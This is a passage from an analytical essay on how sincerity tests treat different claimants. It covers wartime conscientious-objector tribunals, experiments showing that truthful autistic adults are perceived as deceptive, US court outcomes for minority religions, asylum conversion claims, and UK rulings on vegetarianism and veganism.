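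Conscription hearings are the obvious place to look for such evidence. In Britain, over 60,000 people applied for exemption as conscientious objectors during the Second World War. The anthropologist Kelly (2015), in *Citizenship, Cowardice and Freedom of Conscience*, studied their letters, diaries and later interviews. The tribunals, which usually included a judge, a trade union official and often an academic, asked applicants what sacrifices they had made, whether they would use an air-raid shelter, and what they would do if someone attacked their sister.

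Several applicants thought education helped. Mervyn Taggart, a privately educated Quaker, recalled that people without "a certain educational background" were at a very great disadvantage. Ronald Mallone, a trainee teacher, put his success down partly to being used to public speaking. A wartime observer wrote that a man who could express himself clearly had a better chance than an equally sincere man who could not.

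Roy Ridgway, a clerk in a cake factory, had the opposite experience. He became tongue-tied at a practice hearing. At the real one, in July 1940, he said that all the early Christians were pacifists, but could not name any when a judge asked. He was nervous, and the hearing lasted no more than ten minutes. The tribunal ordered him to do non-combatant duties instead of granting a full exemption. A judge told his brother Derrick to take his hands out of his pockets, and Derrick called the tribunal a farce. The tribunal found him "utterly insincere" and gave him no exemption. Rudeness is poor evidence of insincerity, since a man who really believes the state has no right to question his conscience may well be angry when it does.

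Polished answers could also count against an applicant. Judges disliked jargon and clichés, and one complained that organised preparation gave applicants a "veneer". G. C. Field, a philosopher who sat on a tribunal, said that applicants from the same group repeated the same arguments and even the same phrases, which he took as a sign that their ideas were borrowed. The employer 3M raised a similar objection when Julie Holland's request for a vaccine exemption duplicated text from the internet. But people who find it hard to put a belief into words have the most reason to borrow someone else's words. A poorly educated objector was less likely than a university student to have words of his own, so he risked stumbling if he went in unprepared and sounding coached if he learned the standard answers.

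All of this is testimony, mostly from objectors willing to write memoirs or give interviews, and some of it was recorded forty years later. Kelly's figures do not break outcomes down by education. The local tribunals gave unconditional exemption to fewer than 5 percent of applicants, assigned about 65 percent to some alternative service, and rejected the rest. Other things seem to have mattered at least as much as fluency. A long record in a pacifist church was often the most persuasive evidence, and Quakers could expect tribunals to understand them without much explanation.

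In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption for conscientious objectors to men who objected to fighting in Vietnam but not to all wars. One of Justice Thurgood Marshall's reasons was that, of two men with the same complaint against a war, the more articulate, better educated or better advised might win. He was warning of a risk rather than reporting how often it happened. The ruling did nothing to help inarticulate objectors, who lost their chance of exemption along with articulate ones. Ten years later, the Court was gentler with Eddie Thomas, who struggled to state his beliefs precisely.

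West German critics likewise complained that the oral examinations most objectors faced until 1984 favoured pupils from academic schools. Such complaints are plausible, but even a high pass rate among educated applicants would not prove them, because those applicants might also have been more likely to have considered objections.

The surge in Swiss applications after the examination of conscience ended is better evidence, though still indirect. If the government was right that some men had stayed away because of their education or abilities, an articulacy test does part of its harm by deterring people from applying.

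### Truthful autistic speakers

The best experimental evidence on who gets disbelieved concerns autism. Many people think liars fidget and avoid eye contact. Research has not found either to be a reliable sign of lying, but autistic people are often described as doing both. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2021) therefore tested whether people would disbelieve autistic adults who were telling the truth.

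Researchers filmed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults. Each speaker sat in a room with an envelope containing $20 and was told not to take it. An interviewer then asked whether they had, and every speaker in the final sample truthfully said no. The researchers showed the videos, which averaged about two minutes, to 1,410 people online. Each viewer saw one speaker and knew nothing about any diagnosis. About half rated whether the speaker was telling the truth and had left the money alone, and the rest rated the speaker's credibility.

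Viewers judged the autistic speakers more deceptive, by 0.86 points on a scale from 2 to 12. They also rated these speakers lower on competence, by 2.49 points on a scale from 5 to 35, and on character, by 1.91 points on a scale from 6 to 42. They saw no difference in how caring the speakers were.

The researchers had expected particular behaviours to explain the gap in perceived deception, so coders checked every video for five: looking away, repetitive movements, taking figures of speech literally, one-sided conversation and a lack of expression. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these, though 59 speakers may have been too few to reveal small differences. None of the behaviours explained the gap, and one-sided conversation made speakers seem slightly more truthful.

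The viewers did not seem to know what had influenced them. Those who rated truthfulness mentioned eye contact more than any other behaviour, but looking away did not predict the ratings once the researchers accounted for the other behaviours. Others wrote that someone's body language "seemed off" or that she seemed like a nice girl. Six trainee psychologists who did not know the diagnoses rated the autistic speakers as more likely to have a mental or developmental condition. That impression helped to explain the lower ratings for competence and character, but not the ratings for deception. So a judge who ignored eye contact might still disbelieve autistic witnesses without knowing why.

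Some of the gap, however, could reflect education or sex. All the non-autistic speakers were university students, while the autistic speakers came from a research database and a psychology practice, and the researchers did not record their education. Half of the non-autistic speakers were women, compared with fewer than a third of the autistic speakers. The study also included no liars, so although it found that truthful autistic people looked less truthful, it could not test whether viewers would have found it harder to tell honest autistic speakers from dishonest ones.

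Other experiments suggest that the individual behaviours matter only a little. Lim's 2020 thesis, *The effect of Autism Spectrum Disorder behaviours on perceived deception and credibility*, reports four experiments with 1,439 viewers in total. The speakers were not autistic, but in some videos they displayed one of the five behaviours. The results varied widely between experiments, and the combined effects were small. *The Effect of Autistic Behaviors on Evaluations of Deception and Credibility* (2022) reports three similar experiments about everyday conversation, also with weak effects. It probably overlaps with Lim's thesis, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

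A weak effect can still matter when the test has a cutoff. Suppose a tester rejects the 10 percent of sincere people in one group who seem least credible, and sincere people in another group seem less credible by 0.3 standard deviations on average. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the same cutoff will reject about 16 percent of the second group. That would be about six more wrong rejections per hundred sincere people, a smaller gap than critics sometimes imply.

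Logos, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, put 43 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults with similar verbal intelligence into a simulated chatroom where others discussed illegal hacking, then interviewed them about it by video. Of the 19 behaviours and features of memory they measured, only three clearly differed between the groups. The autistic adults had more trouble with figures of speech, hesitated for longer, and varied their tone of voice more. The last result contradicts the common idea that autistic people speak in a monotone. People also varied widely within each group, so advice to expect certain behaviours from an autistic claimant would often be wrong.

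The long hesitations could count against people in an articulacy test, because a questioner may think that someone who pauses is inventing an answer. Written answers might reduce this disadvantage. Logos and colleagues describe a study of job interviews by Norris and colleagues (2024) in which observers either watched a video or read a transcript. Non-autistic candidates came across as more confident and better at communicating on video than on paper, but autistic candidates did not.

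### Telling the tester about a diagnosis

If listeners suspect lies because they have no other explanation for unusual behaviour, a diagnosis could give them that explanation. Lim and colleagues tested this by asking viewers to rate the speaker again, supposing that the speaker was autistic. The gaps in perceived deception and character were no longer significant, but the autistic speakers still seemed less competent. Viewers made the second rating straight after the first, with a description of autism in front of them, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

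Lim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Maras, Marshall and colleagues (2019) in which mock jurors judged a defendant who behaved oddly. Jurors who knew that he was autistic thought him more honest and less guilty. Those who did not know often took his body language and lack of eye contact as signs that he was protecting himself.

Autistic speakers do not always need this help. In another study from 2019, Maras, Crane and colleagues showed mock jurors videos of witnesses describing a staged first-aid incident, and the jurors found autistic and non-autistic witnesses equally credible. Those witnesses spoke without interruption and had no motive to lie, whereas in Lim's study an interviewer asked about possible theft. If suspicion and back-and-forth questioning explain the different results, autistic people who claim an exemption are likely to be at a disadvantage, because a sincerity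 hearing usually involves both.

Disclosure has risks of its own. The claimant has to reveal private medical information, and many autistic adults have no diagnosis to reveal. A tester might believe the claimant is sincere but treat his conviction as a symptom and give it less weight.

### Second-language speakers

Arguing in a second language is harder, but the evidence that it makes people seem less credible is mixed. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar found in 2010 that Americans thought trivia statements slightly less likely to be true when someone read them in a foreign accent, but some later attempts to repeat the result failed. In the experiment by Leal and colleagues, 44 of the 171 people had a first language other than English. They were as eloquent and passionate as the native speakers and offered about as many arguments. Raters also found their answers less predictable, which the researchers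 expect of truthful people. But most of these volunteers had links to a British university and had chosen to be interviewed in English. An asylum seeker who depends on an interpreter would probably find such an interview much harder.

### Moral conviction without an audience

Nearly all research on autism and credibility covers ordinary testimony about whether someone took an envelope, what happened in a chatroom, or where a person grew up. The devil's advocate experiments tested professed opinions, including moral ones, but did not compare autistic speakers with others, or rich speakers with poor ones. So there is little or no direct evidence on how often testers disbelieve autistic people, or people with little schooling, when they sincerely profess a moral view. Listeners could be harsher than in these studies, because they cannot check a belief as they can check an envelope, or kinder,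 if they expect people to struggle when talking about deep convictions.

*Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Hu et al., 2021) measured how autistic people act on moral views when they do not have to explain them. Hu and colleagues offered autistic and non-autistic participants money that they could keep only if a morally bad cause also benefited. Participants made some decisions in front of an observer and others in private. The autistic participants refused the money much more often than the non-autistic participants, whether or not anyone was watching.

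A private refusal is good evidence of conviction because it cannot impress anybody. The sample was small and the sums were modest, so the result does not show that autistic people are more principled in general, but it does count against treating awkward speech as a sign of weak belief. The researchers described the autistic participants as more inflexible in following a moral rule. A draft board that knew a man had turned down money this way in private would more likely have called him sincere.

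## Do minority religions lose more often when courts examine sincerity?

American courts have ruled on thousands of requests for religious exemptions, and researchers who counted the outcomes have not found that minority religions lose more often in general. Some minorities and some Christians have lost more often in some periods. But people can lose these cases for many reasons, and a judge's doubt about their sincerity is one of the rarer ones.

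### Three decades of federal rulings

Law professors Gregory Sisk and Michael Heise have produced the longest series of counts, covering one decade of federal rulings at a time. They count each judge's vote separately, so a case before three appeals judges counts three times. They compare each religion with a broad group of other Christians, holding constant the type of case and facts about the judge, such as religion and professional background.

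Sisk's *How Traditional and Minority Religions Fare in the Courts* reports that in the first decade, 1986 to 1995, judges sided with the claimant in 35.6 percent of 1,198 votes. Jews, Native Americans and members of other small religions did about as well as the comparison group. Muslims may have done worse, but the result depended on how the researchers divided the data.

Catholics and Baptists clearly did worse. If another Christian had a 40 percent chance of winning a judge's vote, the estimates imply that a Catholic with a similar case had about a 20 percent chance, and a Baptist about 11 percent. These figures are rough because they rest on 75 votes in Catholic cases and 36 in Baptist ones.

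Many of the losing claims came from institutions that objected to employment, labour or licensing laws. One Catholic hospital challenged the loss of its accreditation after it refused to provide training in sterilisation and abortion. Sisk suggests that judges find it easier to tolerate an unusual diet than a familiar religious view they oppose politically. This is his interpretation, as the study did not measure judges' views of the claims. Either way, a judge could rule against the hospital without doubting that its owners were sincere.

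James Brent studied federal appeals courts over roughly the same years and found the opposite, that mainstream Christians won more often than everyone else. He included unpublished rulings, which Sisk left out, and grouped Catholics with the major Protestant churches. Sisk concedes that including unpublished rulings is arguably the better way to count who wins, so the evidence for that decade is unsettled.

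For the second decade, 1996 to 2005, Sisk and Heise (2012), in *Muslims and Religious Liberty in the Era of 9/11*, analysed 1,631 judges' votes, this time including some unpublished rulings. Other things being equal, Muslims had a 22 percent chance of winning a judge's vote, compared with 38 percent for everyone else. Catholics and Baptists no longer did worse than other Christians. Black separatist groups also did badly, but Buddhists and Rastafarians did better than average, so a dislike of small religions would not by itself explain the results.

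Sisk and Heise looked at prisoners and other claimants separately and concluded that Muslims had not brought weaker claims. They think the most likely explanation is that judges shared a fear of Islam as a security threat. If fear of terrorism were the main cause, one might expect a change after the attacks of September 2001, but they found no clear one. The gap was also less certain than its size suggests, because it was highly significant in one of their two main models but just short of the usual threshold for significance in the other.

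By the third decade, most of the gap had disappeared. Heise and Sisk, in *Approaching Equilibrium in Free Exercise of Religion Cases?*, analysed 2,847 votes from 2006 to 2015 and estimated the probability of success at 34.1 percent for Muslims and 38.9 percent for others. The difference could easily be due to chance. They warn that this does not prove equal treatment, and the true figure for Muslims could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 39 percent.

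The table shows how each group did in the three decades. Where there are percentages, the first is the group's estimated chance of winning a vote and the second is everyone else's.

| Claimants | 1986–1995 | 1996–2005 | 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Baptists | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Muslims | Possibly lower | Lower (22% v 38%) | No clear difference (34% v 39%) |
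| Orthodox Jews | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower (25% v 38%) |
| Rastafarians | Not counted separately | Higher | Lower (23% v 38%) |
| Buddhists | Not counted separately | Higher | Higher (60% v 38%) |
| Native Americans | No clear difference | No clear difference | Possibly higher (47% v 37%) |
| Black separatists | Not counted separately | Lower | No clear difference |
| No religious affiliation | Left out | Left out | Lower (25% v 39%) |

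Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The three studies made 37 comparisons between a religious group and other Christians, and about two of them would look significant at the usual threshold even if there were no real differences. The Rastafarian results are likely examples, since they rest on about 50 votes in each decade and point in opposite directions. The figure for Buddhists in the last decade rests on only 23 votes.

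The low figure for people without a religious affiliation is simpler to explain. The law protects religious practice, and most of these claimants were openly secular or made claims in which the court could find no clear religious basis. A judge could reject a claim for this reason without finding the claimant insincere.

Heise and Sisk also found that a claimant's odds of winning a judge's vote roughly doubled when the judge shared the claimant's religion. Judges of religions other than Christianity and Judaism cast only about 1 percent of the votes, so a Muslim or Buddhist claimant could hardly ever benefit. However, claimants had done worse before judges of their own religion in the previous decade, so this may not be a lasting pattern.

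### State courts after 1990

Until 1990, the Supreme Court officially required the government to have a very strong reason for burdening someone's religion. The Court largely abandoned that rule in *Employment Division v. Smith*, a case about the religious use of the drug peyote. The government no longer had to justify a law that was neutral towards religion and applied to everybody.

In *Responsible Religious Freedom*, Earley (2024) compared how different religions fared in 819 state-court rulings from 1972 to 2022. After the Smith decision, the success rate of minority religions fell by 46 percent, compared with 31 percent for Catholics, Protestants and other Christians. Over the whole period, claimants won 36 percent of cases when the court made the government justify itself, but only 8 percent when it deferred to the government. Earley concludes that closer scrutiny of the government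 reduces unequal outcomes for marginalised religions.

Minorities generally won more often than the Christian majority, so the steeper fall in their win rate did not leave them further behind. The fall suggests only that minorities have more to lose when courts stop asking the government for reasons. Even this is uncertain, because courts reduced their scrutiny by about the same proportion for both groups (42 and 40 percent). That makes it harder to explain why minorities' win rate fell more. Earley also acknowledges that other things changed between the two periods.

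Scrutiny in this study means scrutiny of the government, and courts can demand a great deal from officials without requiring claimants to prove anything more about their beliefs. In one of Earley's examples, Hmong immigrants from Laos lost their case even though the judge believed them. Their son, Neng Yang, died in Rhode Island after a seizure, and the state medical examiner performed an autopsy without telling them, though their religion forbids autopsies. A federal judge first ruled for the parents, but after the Smith decision he withdrew that ruling and ruled against them. He still accepted that the law had profoundly harmed their religious freedom.

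### Who is found insincere?

Xiao Wang's study of federal appeals courts is more useful here because it isolates sincerity. It covers 291 cases from 1994 to June 2022 in which a court ruled on a claimant's sincerity under either of two federal laws protecting religious practice. The courts found 270 claimants sincere (93 percent) and 21 insincere. Wang infers that the requirement has become almost empty.

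Courts found claimants without a lawyer insincere in 16 of 84 cases (19.0 percent), compared with 5 of 207 (2.4 percent) for claimants who had one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few findings of insincerity. If courts had found three more claimants with lawyers insincere, the ratio between the two rates would have been about five to one instead of eight to one.

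The gap does not prove that courts misjudge people who represent themselves, since lawyers may turn away clients they doubt. Many people without lawyers are in prison, where officials have more chances to collect evidence against them. A fair comparison would need equally sincere claimants in similar circumstances, some with lawyers and some without.

Where a person sued may also have mattered. Appeals courts in four regional circuits found no one insincere in 92 cases, while the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, found insincerity in 6 of 31. Its judges may have been more suspicious, or it may have heard different kinds of cases.

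Twenty-one findings are far too few to compare religions. A religion whose members brought 5 percent of the cases would average about one finding of insincerity, so none or three would mean little. Even if judges doubted Rastafarians twice as often as everyone else, this sample would probably not reveal it.

Courts can also find claimants sincere because nobody disputes it. In three of the six full Supreme Court decisions that Wang examined under the same two laws, the government conceded that the claimants were sincere. If governments often concede sincerity in the appeals courts too, the 93 percent figure overstates how often claimants pass when someone tests their sincerity.

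### Claims that never reach a judge

Prison chaplains, employers and other officials make most decisions about religious exemptions, and only some of the people they refuse go to court. Unequal treatment at this stage may not show up in court statistics.

Suppose 1,000 sincere prisoners from each of two religions ask for a special diet, and chaplains refuse 50 from the first religion and 200 from the second. One in ten of those refused sues, and 40 percent of the lawsuits succeed, so the first religion wins 2 of 5 cases and the second wins 8 of 20. A researcher who looked only at court cases would find the same success rate for both religions, even though 192 sincere members of the second still don't get the diet, compared with 48 of the first.

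A religion could even win more often in court because officials treat it worse. If chaplains refused very strong requests from its members, those members would bring stronger lawsuits and might win more of them. A high success rate, such as the Buddhists' 60 percent, could therefore result from fair judges or from unfair officials.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust which claims they bring when the law changes. Claimants won 35.6, 35.5 and 37.7 percent of the votes in the three federal studies, although the law changed several times over those thirty years. In the first study, claimants did better after the Smith decision, even though it had made their claims harder to win. Sisk attributes this partly to a new law in 1993 and partly to claimants who recast their complaints as free speech cases. When people respond to a stricter rule by bringing different cases, the success rate is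 a poor measure of how strict the rule is.

These figures also leave out settlements, so they miss people who got what they wanted that way. Heise and Sisk mention that the federal government settled claims by allowing hundreds of Native Americans outside recognised tribes to possess eagle feathers, which many of them consider sacred.

Other people lose before they reach court. At the Minneapolis–St. Paul airport, Somali Muslim taxi drivers refused passengers who were openly carrying alcohol. The airport authority and the drivers agreed that these drivers would put a light on their cabs so that a dispatcher could send such passengers to someone else. According to Sisk and Heise, the authority dropped the plan after receiving many hostile emails and calls, and later began suspending drivers who refused a fare. The callers mostly objected to accommodating the belief, whether or not the drivers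 held it. The drivers eventually sued, but in state court, so their case is not in the federal data.

According to McCrary, prison officials usually accept that a prisoner is sincere, and the requests they reject are mainly ones that are frivolous or look like attempts to game the system. If he is right, false rejections may be uncommon at this stage too. But even if the overall rate is low, it could differ greatly between religions, and his essay gives no figures for the overall rate or the differences.

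### What judges expect religion to look like

McCrary mainly argues that courts have counted more and more beliefs as religious since the sincerity test began with the Ballard case in the 1940s, and that this has helped many people with unusual views.

But the test also treats religion as mainly a matter of what an individual believes inwardly. McCrary argues that this idea comes from white Protestantism, and that judges find it harder to recognise people as sincere believers when their religion consists more of ritual or of belonging to a group. On this view, a judge with no hostility towards a religion could still look for the wrong evidence.

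He finds an example in *Ramirez v. Collier* (2022). John Ramirez, a Texas death row prisoner, wanted his Baptist pastor to lay hands on him and pray aloud during his execution. In an earlier lawsuit, he had said the pastor did not need to touch him. Justice Clarence Thomas thought Ramirez had changed his request to delay his death, but the other eight justices concluded he was probably sincere. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that prayer and the laying on of hands are "traditional forms of religious exercise".

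Thomas pointed out in his dissent that tradition is not supposed to matter, and McCrary agrees with him on this. A man who asked for a ritual that no judge had heard of, after saying he did not need it, might have found it harder to persuade eight justices. We cannot tell from one case whether he would have failed. Roberts also had statements from Ramirez and his pastor, which would have been evidence of sincerity in any religion.

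The federal figures fit McCrary's argument only in part. Orthodox Jews, whose religious practice is often conspicuous, did worse than others in 2006–2015, while Reform Jews did not. But Native Americans did at least as well as other Christians in all three decades, although their religions are often hard to separate from community life. Buddhists did better than almost every other group. These results count against a simple hierarchy with Protestants at the top. However, McCrary's argument is about who seems sincere, so figures on who wins cannot refute it.

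His best evidence is the large Protestant share of draft exemptions, but other factors could explain it. Protestants made up a large share of the population, and pacifist churches such as the Quakers encouraged their members to apply. Without approval rates, we cannot tell whether boards disbelieved other applicants.

### Asylum seekers who change religion

Sincerity is harder for asylum officials to judge. A convert from Islam to Christianity may be in serious danger if she is sent back to Iran, so a sincere conversion can be a reason to grant asylum. That gives people a strong incentive to pretend. Officials cannot easily check what an applicant did in her home country, where she may have had to keep her new religion secret, so they often ask what she knows about the religion.

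Doctrinal knowledge is some evidence of belief. Someone who says she has attended weekly Bible classes for two years but has never heard of Easter is probably not telling the truth. But a pretender can memorise the Ten Commandments in an afternoon, and a sincere convert who reads poorly may have learned her religion from songs and conversations. The UN refugee agency's 2004 guidelines on religious claims warn that knowledge varies with education, age and sex, and that extensive testing is not always useful.

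American appeals courts have sometimes corrected officials who relied on such tests. In *Rizal v. Gonzales* (2006), an immigration judge had disbelieved an Indonesian man's claim that he had been persecuted as a Christian, partly because he knew little about Christian doctrine. The appeals court sent the case back, reasoning that people can belong to a religion, and be persecuted for it, without knowing its teachings in detail. But Wang cites another 2006 case, *Lie v. Attorney General*, in which an appeals court upheld an immigration judge who had doubted the sincerity of an applicant's religious beliefs.

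Officials can also judge whether a belief is correct instead of whether the applicant holds it. In 2019, Britain's Home Office refused asylum to an Iranian man who said he had become a Christian because Christianity was a peaceful religion. The refusal letter quoted violent passages from the Bible to show that he was wrong. But millions of Christians have read the same Bible and think their religion is peaceful, so the passages did not show that he was insincere. After public criticism, the Home Office agreed to reconsider.

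Christianity is the largest religion in both the United States and Britain, so these applicants' disadvantage can't be explained by officials never having heard of their beliefs. Familiarity may have hurt them, since an official who went to Sunday school can think of many more questions about Christianity than about a religion he doesn't know. These cases show how a knowledge test can go wrong, but not how often it does, or whether it rejects more sincere converts than pretenders.

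### Which groups are at a disadvantage?

People without lawyers are the most clearly disadvantaged when courts judge sincerity, and this may affect some religions more than others. Prisoners' cases made up 45 percent of all votes in the federal data for 2006–2015, but 61 percent of those involving Orthodox Jews, 70 percent for Buddhists and 75 percent for Rastafarians. Prisoners are probably less likely than other claimants to have a lawyer. If so, judges could treat every religion alike and still find members of these religions insincere more often, which would be an unintended disparate impact.

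There is fairly good evidence that Muslims were less likely to win cases between 1996 and 2005, but little evidence that a large disadvantage remained in the following decade. Orthodox Jews did worse in that later decade, and the result is strong enough to take seriously, but Heise and Sisk could find no obvious reason for it. The evidence about Rastafarians is much weaker. We can't tell from these results whether judges doubted the claimants' sincerity, or believed them and ruled for the government anyway.

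The evidence does not support the claim that American courts disbelieve members of minority religions in general. It does not rule it out either, because courts rarely find anyone insincere, and chaplains and employers make most of the decisions. A prison system could learn more by recording the religion of everyone who asks for an accommodation and the reason for each refusal.

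## Why do radical moral views look insincere?

Someone with a radical moral view may be wealthy, articulate and a member of a mainstream church, and still face a tester who can't imagine anyone holding that view. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented in the Ballard case, thought this problem was serious enough that courts should stop examining other people's faith altogether.

### Jackson's dissent

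The majority barred juries from deciding whether the Ballards' religious claims were true. Jackson answered that this removed the best evidence of whether the Ballards believed them. The usual way to show that someone lied about an event is to show that it never happened. Jurors who may not consider whether it happened will still ask whether anybody could believe it did, and will treat that as a question about sincerity.

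Jackson also doubted that people can judge experiences they have never had. Drawing on the psychologist William James, he argued that religious experience keeps religion alive, and that people who have had none "are likely not to understand and are almost certain not to believe" someone who has. Chapman discusses this argument under the name "the nonbeliever's bias". Something similar could happen with moral views. A judge who has swatted flies all his life may find it hard to believe that a claimant grieves for them.

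Chapman accepts that implausibility is evidence of insincerity, but he thinks courts can still assess sincerity under a rule that forbids them to infer that a claimant is lying from the strangeness of his belief. They may consider whether he has something to gain and whether his story fits what he said and did before. They may also consider that nobody else in his religion shares the belief, but only alongside other evidence. If a jury decides the case, the judge should explain the rule to the jurors.

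Chapman also thinks Jackson exaggerated the bias. Jackson saw "nothing but humbug" in the Ballards' teachings, yet he recognised that this opinion might make him unfair to them. Most people have a friend or relative whose beliefs they find incredible, and don't usually think that person is lying. Chapman adds that juries are more varied than judges, though he knows of no study of how juries decide religious sincerity.

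This reply is weak because jurors may not be able to follow the instruction. Chapman sees no reason to think this bias is especially hard to put aside. But when he explains suspicion creep, he says lawyers have long known that people struggle to ignore relevant evidence, even when the rules exclude it. If a judge's doubts about a claimant can affect the rest of a ruling, the judge's opinion of the belief can probably affect those doubts. Mohammadi, in *Sincerity, Religious Questions, and the Accommodation Claims of Muslim Prisoners*, argues that courts do not in practice separate sincerity from content, though they claim to. This supports Jackson's diagnosis more than his remedy, since a court that may not ask about sincerity has to treat pretenders and believers alike.

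### How rarity changes the odds

An unbiased judge can also doubt that people who profess a rare view are sincere. Suppose he thinks that 1 person in 1,000 holds the view and 2 in 1,000 pretend to. His test passes 90 percent of sincere people and 20 percent of pretenders. Out of 1,000 people, an average of 0.9 believers and 0.4 pretenders pass, so someone who passes has a 69 percent chance (0.9/1.3) of being sincere. If 300 in 1,000 hold the view, and the pass rates and the number of pretenders stay the same, the chance is 99.9 percent (270/270.4).

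The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds that a person who passes is sincere = (believers ÷ pretenders) × (0.9 ÷ 0.2)

Passing multiplies the odds by 4.5, whatever the view. The starting odds depend on how many believers there are for each pretender, so a rare view is suspect only if pretenders are common relative to believers. These examples use the same test:

| Believers per 1,000 | Pretenders per 1,000 | Chance that a person who passes is sincere |
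|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 95.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 69.2% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 18.4% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 97.8% |

The last row may describe many radical views. A man who wants to avoid the army will usually claim a belief the draft board has heard of, and has little reason to invent one that makes him sound mad. If professing a view brings only ridicule, perhaps almost no one pretends to hold it.

The 69 percent figure is justified if the judge has evidence for both of his numbers. He might know that the view brings a valuable exemption and that hardly anyone claimed to hold it before the exemption existed. The 71 South Korean men who refused service because of personal beliefs before the 2018 rulings usually faced prison, so they had little reason to pretend, and their number is a rough minimum for how many secular objectors are sincere. Even if the 69 percent figure is justified, it is enough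 to win in an American court, where a claimant usually has to show only that he is more likely than not to be sincere.

Often, though, the judge has no such evidence and guesses from the people he knows. People with unpopular views tend to keep quiet about them, so he has probably met more of them than he realises. If 10 people in 1,000 hold the view, the right figure is 96 percent, and his estimate differs only because he fails to imagine that so many people hold it.

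A judge can also count the strangeness of a view twice, first by starting with low odds because the view is rare, and then by marking down the claimant's explanation because it sounds odd. If this cuts the pass rate of sincere people from 90 to 50 percent, the share of those passing who are sincere also falls, to 56 percent. Chapman's rule would help with both mistakes if judges could follow it, because they would look at the claimant's motives and history instead of the oddness of the belief.

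### Benjamin Lay

Benjamin Lay, an English Quaker born in 1682, had some of the most extreme moral views of his time. He had seen slavery firsthand while keeping a shop in Barbados. In the 1730s he moved to Pennsylvania, where many prominent Quakers owned slaves, and demanded that the Quakers expel slaveholders. At a large Quaker meeting in 1738 he ran a sword through a hollow book that hid a bladder of red juice, splattering nearby slaveholders with what looked like blood. The Quakers disowned him. According to Marcus Rediker's 2017 biography, he lived in a cave, made his own clothes, ate no meat and refused anything produced by slave labour.

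Lay would do very well on a cost test, because he lost his standing in the religious community that mattered most to him and lived uncomfortably for decades. He spent twenty years spinning flax at home, which would have brought him little attention, although a sceptic could still say that he enjoyed the attention he got. He would do well on most consistency tests too, although a strict tester might object that in Barbados he had struck enslaved people who stole from his shop, which he later regretted.

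Lay's result on an articulacy test is harder to predict. His long book against slavery, which Benjamin Franklin printed, was rambling and badly organised. According to one story, when Franklin pointed out the disorder, Lay told him to print the parts in any order he liked. An examiner who valued calm, step-by-step argument would probably have marked him down.

Lay's case shows that a sincerity test can favour outliers. Radical views are often harder to live by than ordinary ones, so people who do live by them leave more evidence of their sincerity. Suppose 1 in 10 sincere abolitionists would have lived as Lay did, but only 1 in 10,000 pretenders. Evidence that he lived that way would multiply the odds that he was sincere by 1,000. A tester who first expected two pretenders for every believer would end up 99.8 percent sure that Lay was sincere.

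But a tester who required that much sacrifice would reject the other nine sincere abolitionists. Someone who agreed with Lay but had a family to support might have avoided slave-grown sugar and argued with her neighbours, without doing anything that would lead someone to write her biography.

Lay's opponents do not seem to have thought he was lying, either. They called him a troublemaker, and some thought he was mad, so they could dismiss him without doubting his sincerity.

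### Veganism, vegetarianism and British law

British law protects employees from discrimination over philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and it has a formal test for which beliefs count. The test comes from *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson*, a 2009 case about Tim Nicholson, who said he had lost his job because he believed people have a moral duty to prevent catastrophic climate change. An appeal judge ruled that the law could protect this belief if Nicholson genuinely held it. He set out five criteria:

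- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the information currently available.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It must be cogent, serious, cohesive and important to a certain degree.
- It must deserve respect in a democratic society, fit with human dignity, and not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

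Only the first criterion is a sincerity test. The others determine which sincere beliefs the law will protect. The fourth could still hurt some people who do badly on articulacy tests, because a tribunal may take a person's muddled account of a belief as evidence that the belief itself lacks cogency.

Two rulings by the same judge, Robin Postle, show how much depends on the fourth criterion. In 2019 he heard the case of Conisbee, a waiter who complained that his employers had discriminated against him for being a vegetarian. The employers accepted that his belief was genuine, but Postle ruled that vegetarianism did not qualify, partly because people become vegetarians for many reasons, including health, taste and concern for animals, whereas he thought vegans largely shared the same reasons. He also called vegetarianism a lifestyle choice.

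A few months later, Postle ruled that ethical veganism does qualify. The claimant, Jordi Casamitjana, had worked for an animal welfare charity. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr J Casamitjana Costa v The League Against Cruel Sports* (2020) records that he would not eat figs because they might contain wasp larvae. If a place was within an hour's walk, he usually went on foot, because a bus might hit insects or birds. He avoided banknotes made with animal products and had not dated a non-vegan since becoming vegan. The charity conceded that he was sincere and that ethical veganism could qualify, so nobody cross-examined him.

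The more radical view won, which is evidence against the idea that the British criteria simply penalise outliers. Someone who objects to only one social convention may have more trouble showing that their belief is serious than someone whose belief governs their food, clothes, travel and friendships. In *Dr David Mackereth v The Department for Work and Pensions & Anor*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that some of a doctor's beliefs about how society should treat transgender people failed the fourth criterion because of how narrowly he had defined them.

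The contrast between Conisbee and Casamitjana is still hard to defend. *A critique of the decision in Conisbee* (Cranmer and Sandberg, 2020) points out that Marxists also disagree about what their philosophy means, yet few people would call Marxism too incoherent to be a belief. It also quotes Peter Edge, who observes that a Buddhist and an atheist may have quite different reasons for being vegan. Conisbee said that animals should not be bred, caged or killed for food, but Postle judged him partly by other vegetarians' reasons. If a Quaker opposes war on principle, it shouldn't matter to his case that other people oppose it because it is expensive.

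Postle also said that ethical veganism does not offend society and is increasingly recognised nationally. Lay could not have said either about abolitionism in 1738. But both rulings came from the lowest level of tribunal, and *Casamitjana v The League Against Cruel Sports*, a note by the barristers' chambers 3PB, explains that the veganism ruling depended on its facts and does not bind other judges.

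### The woman with the colander

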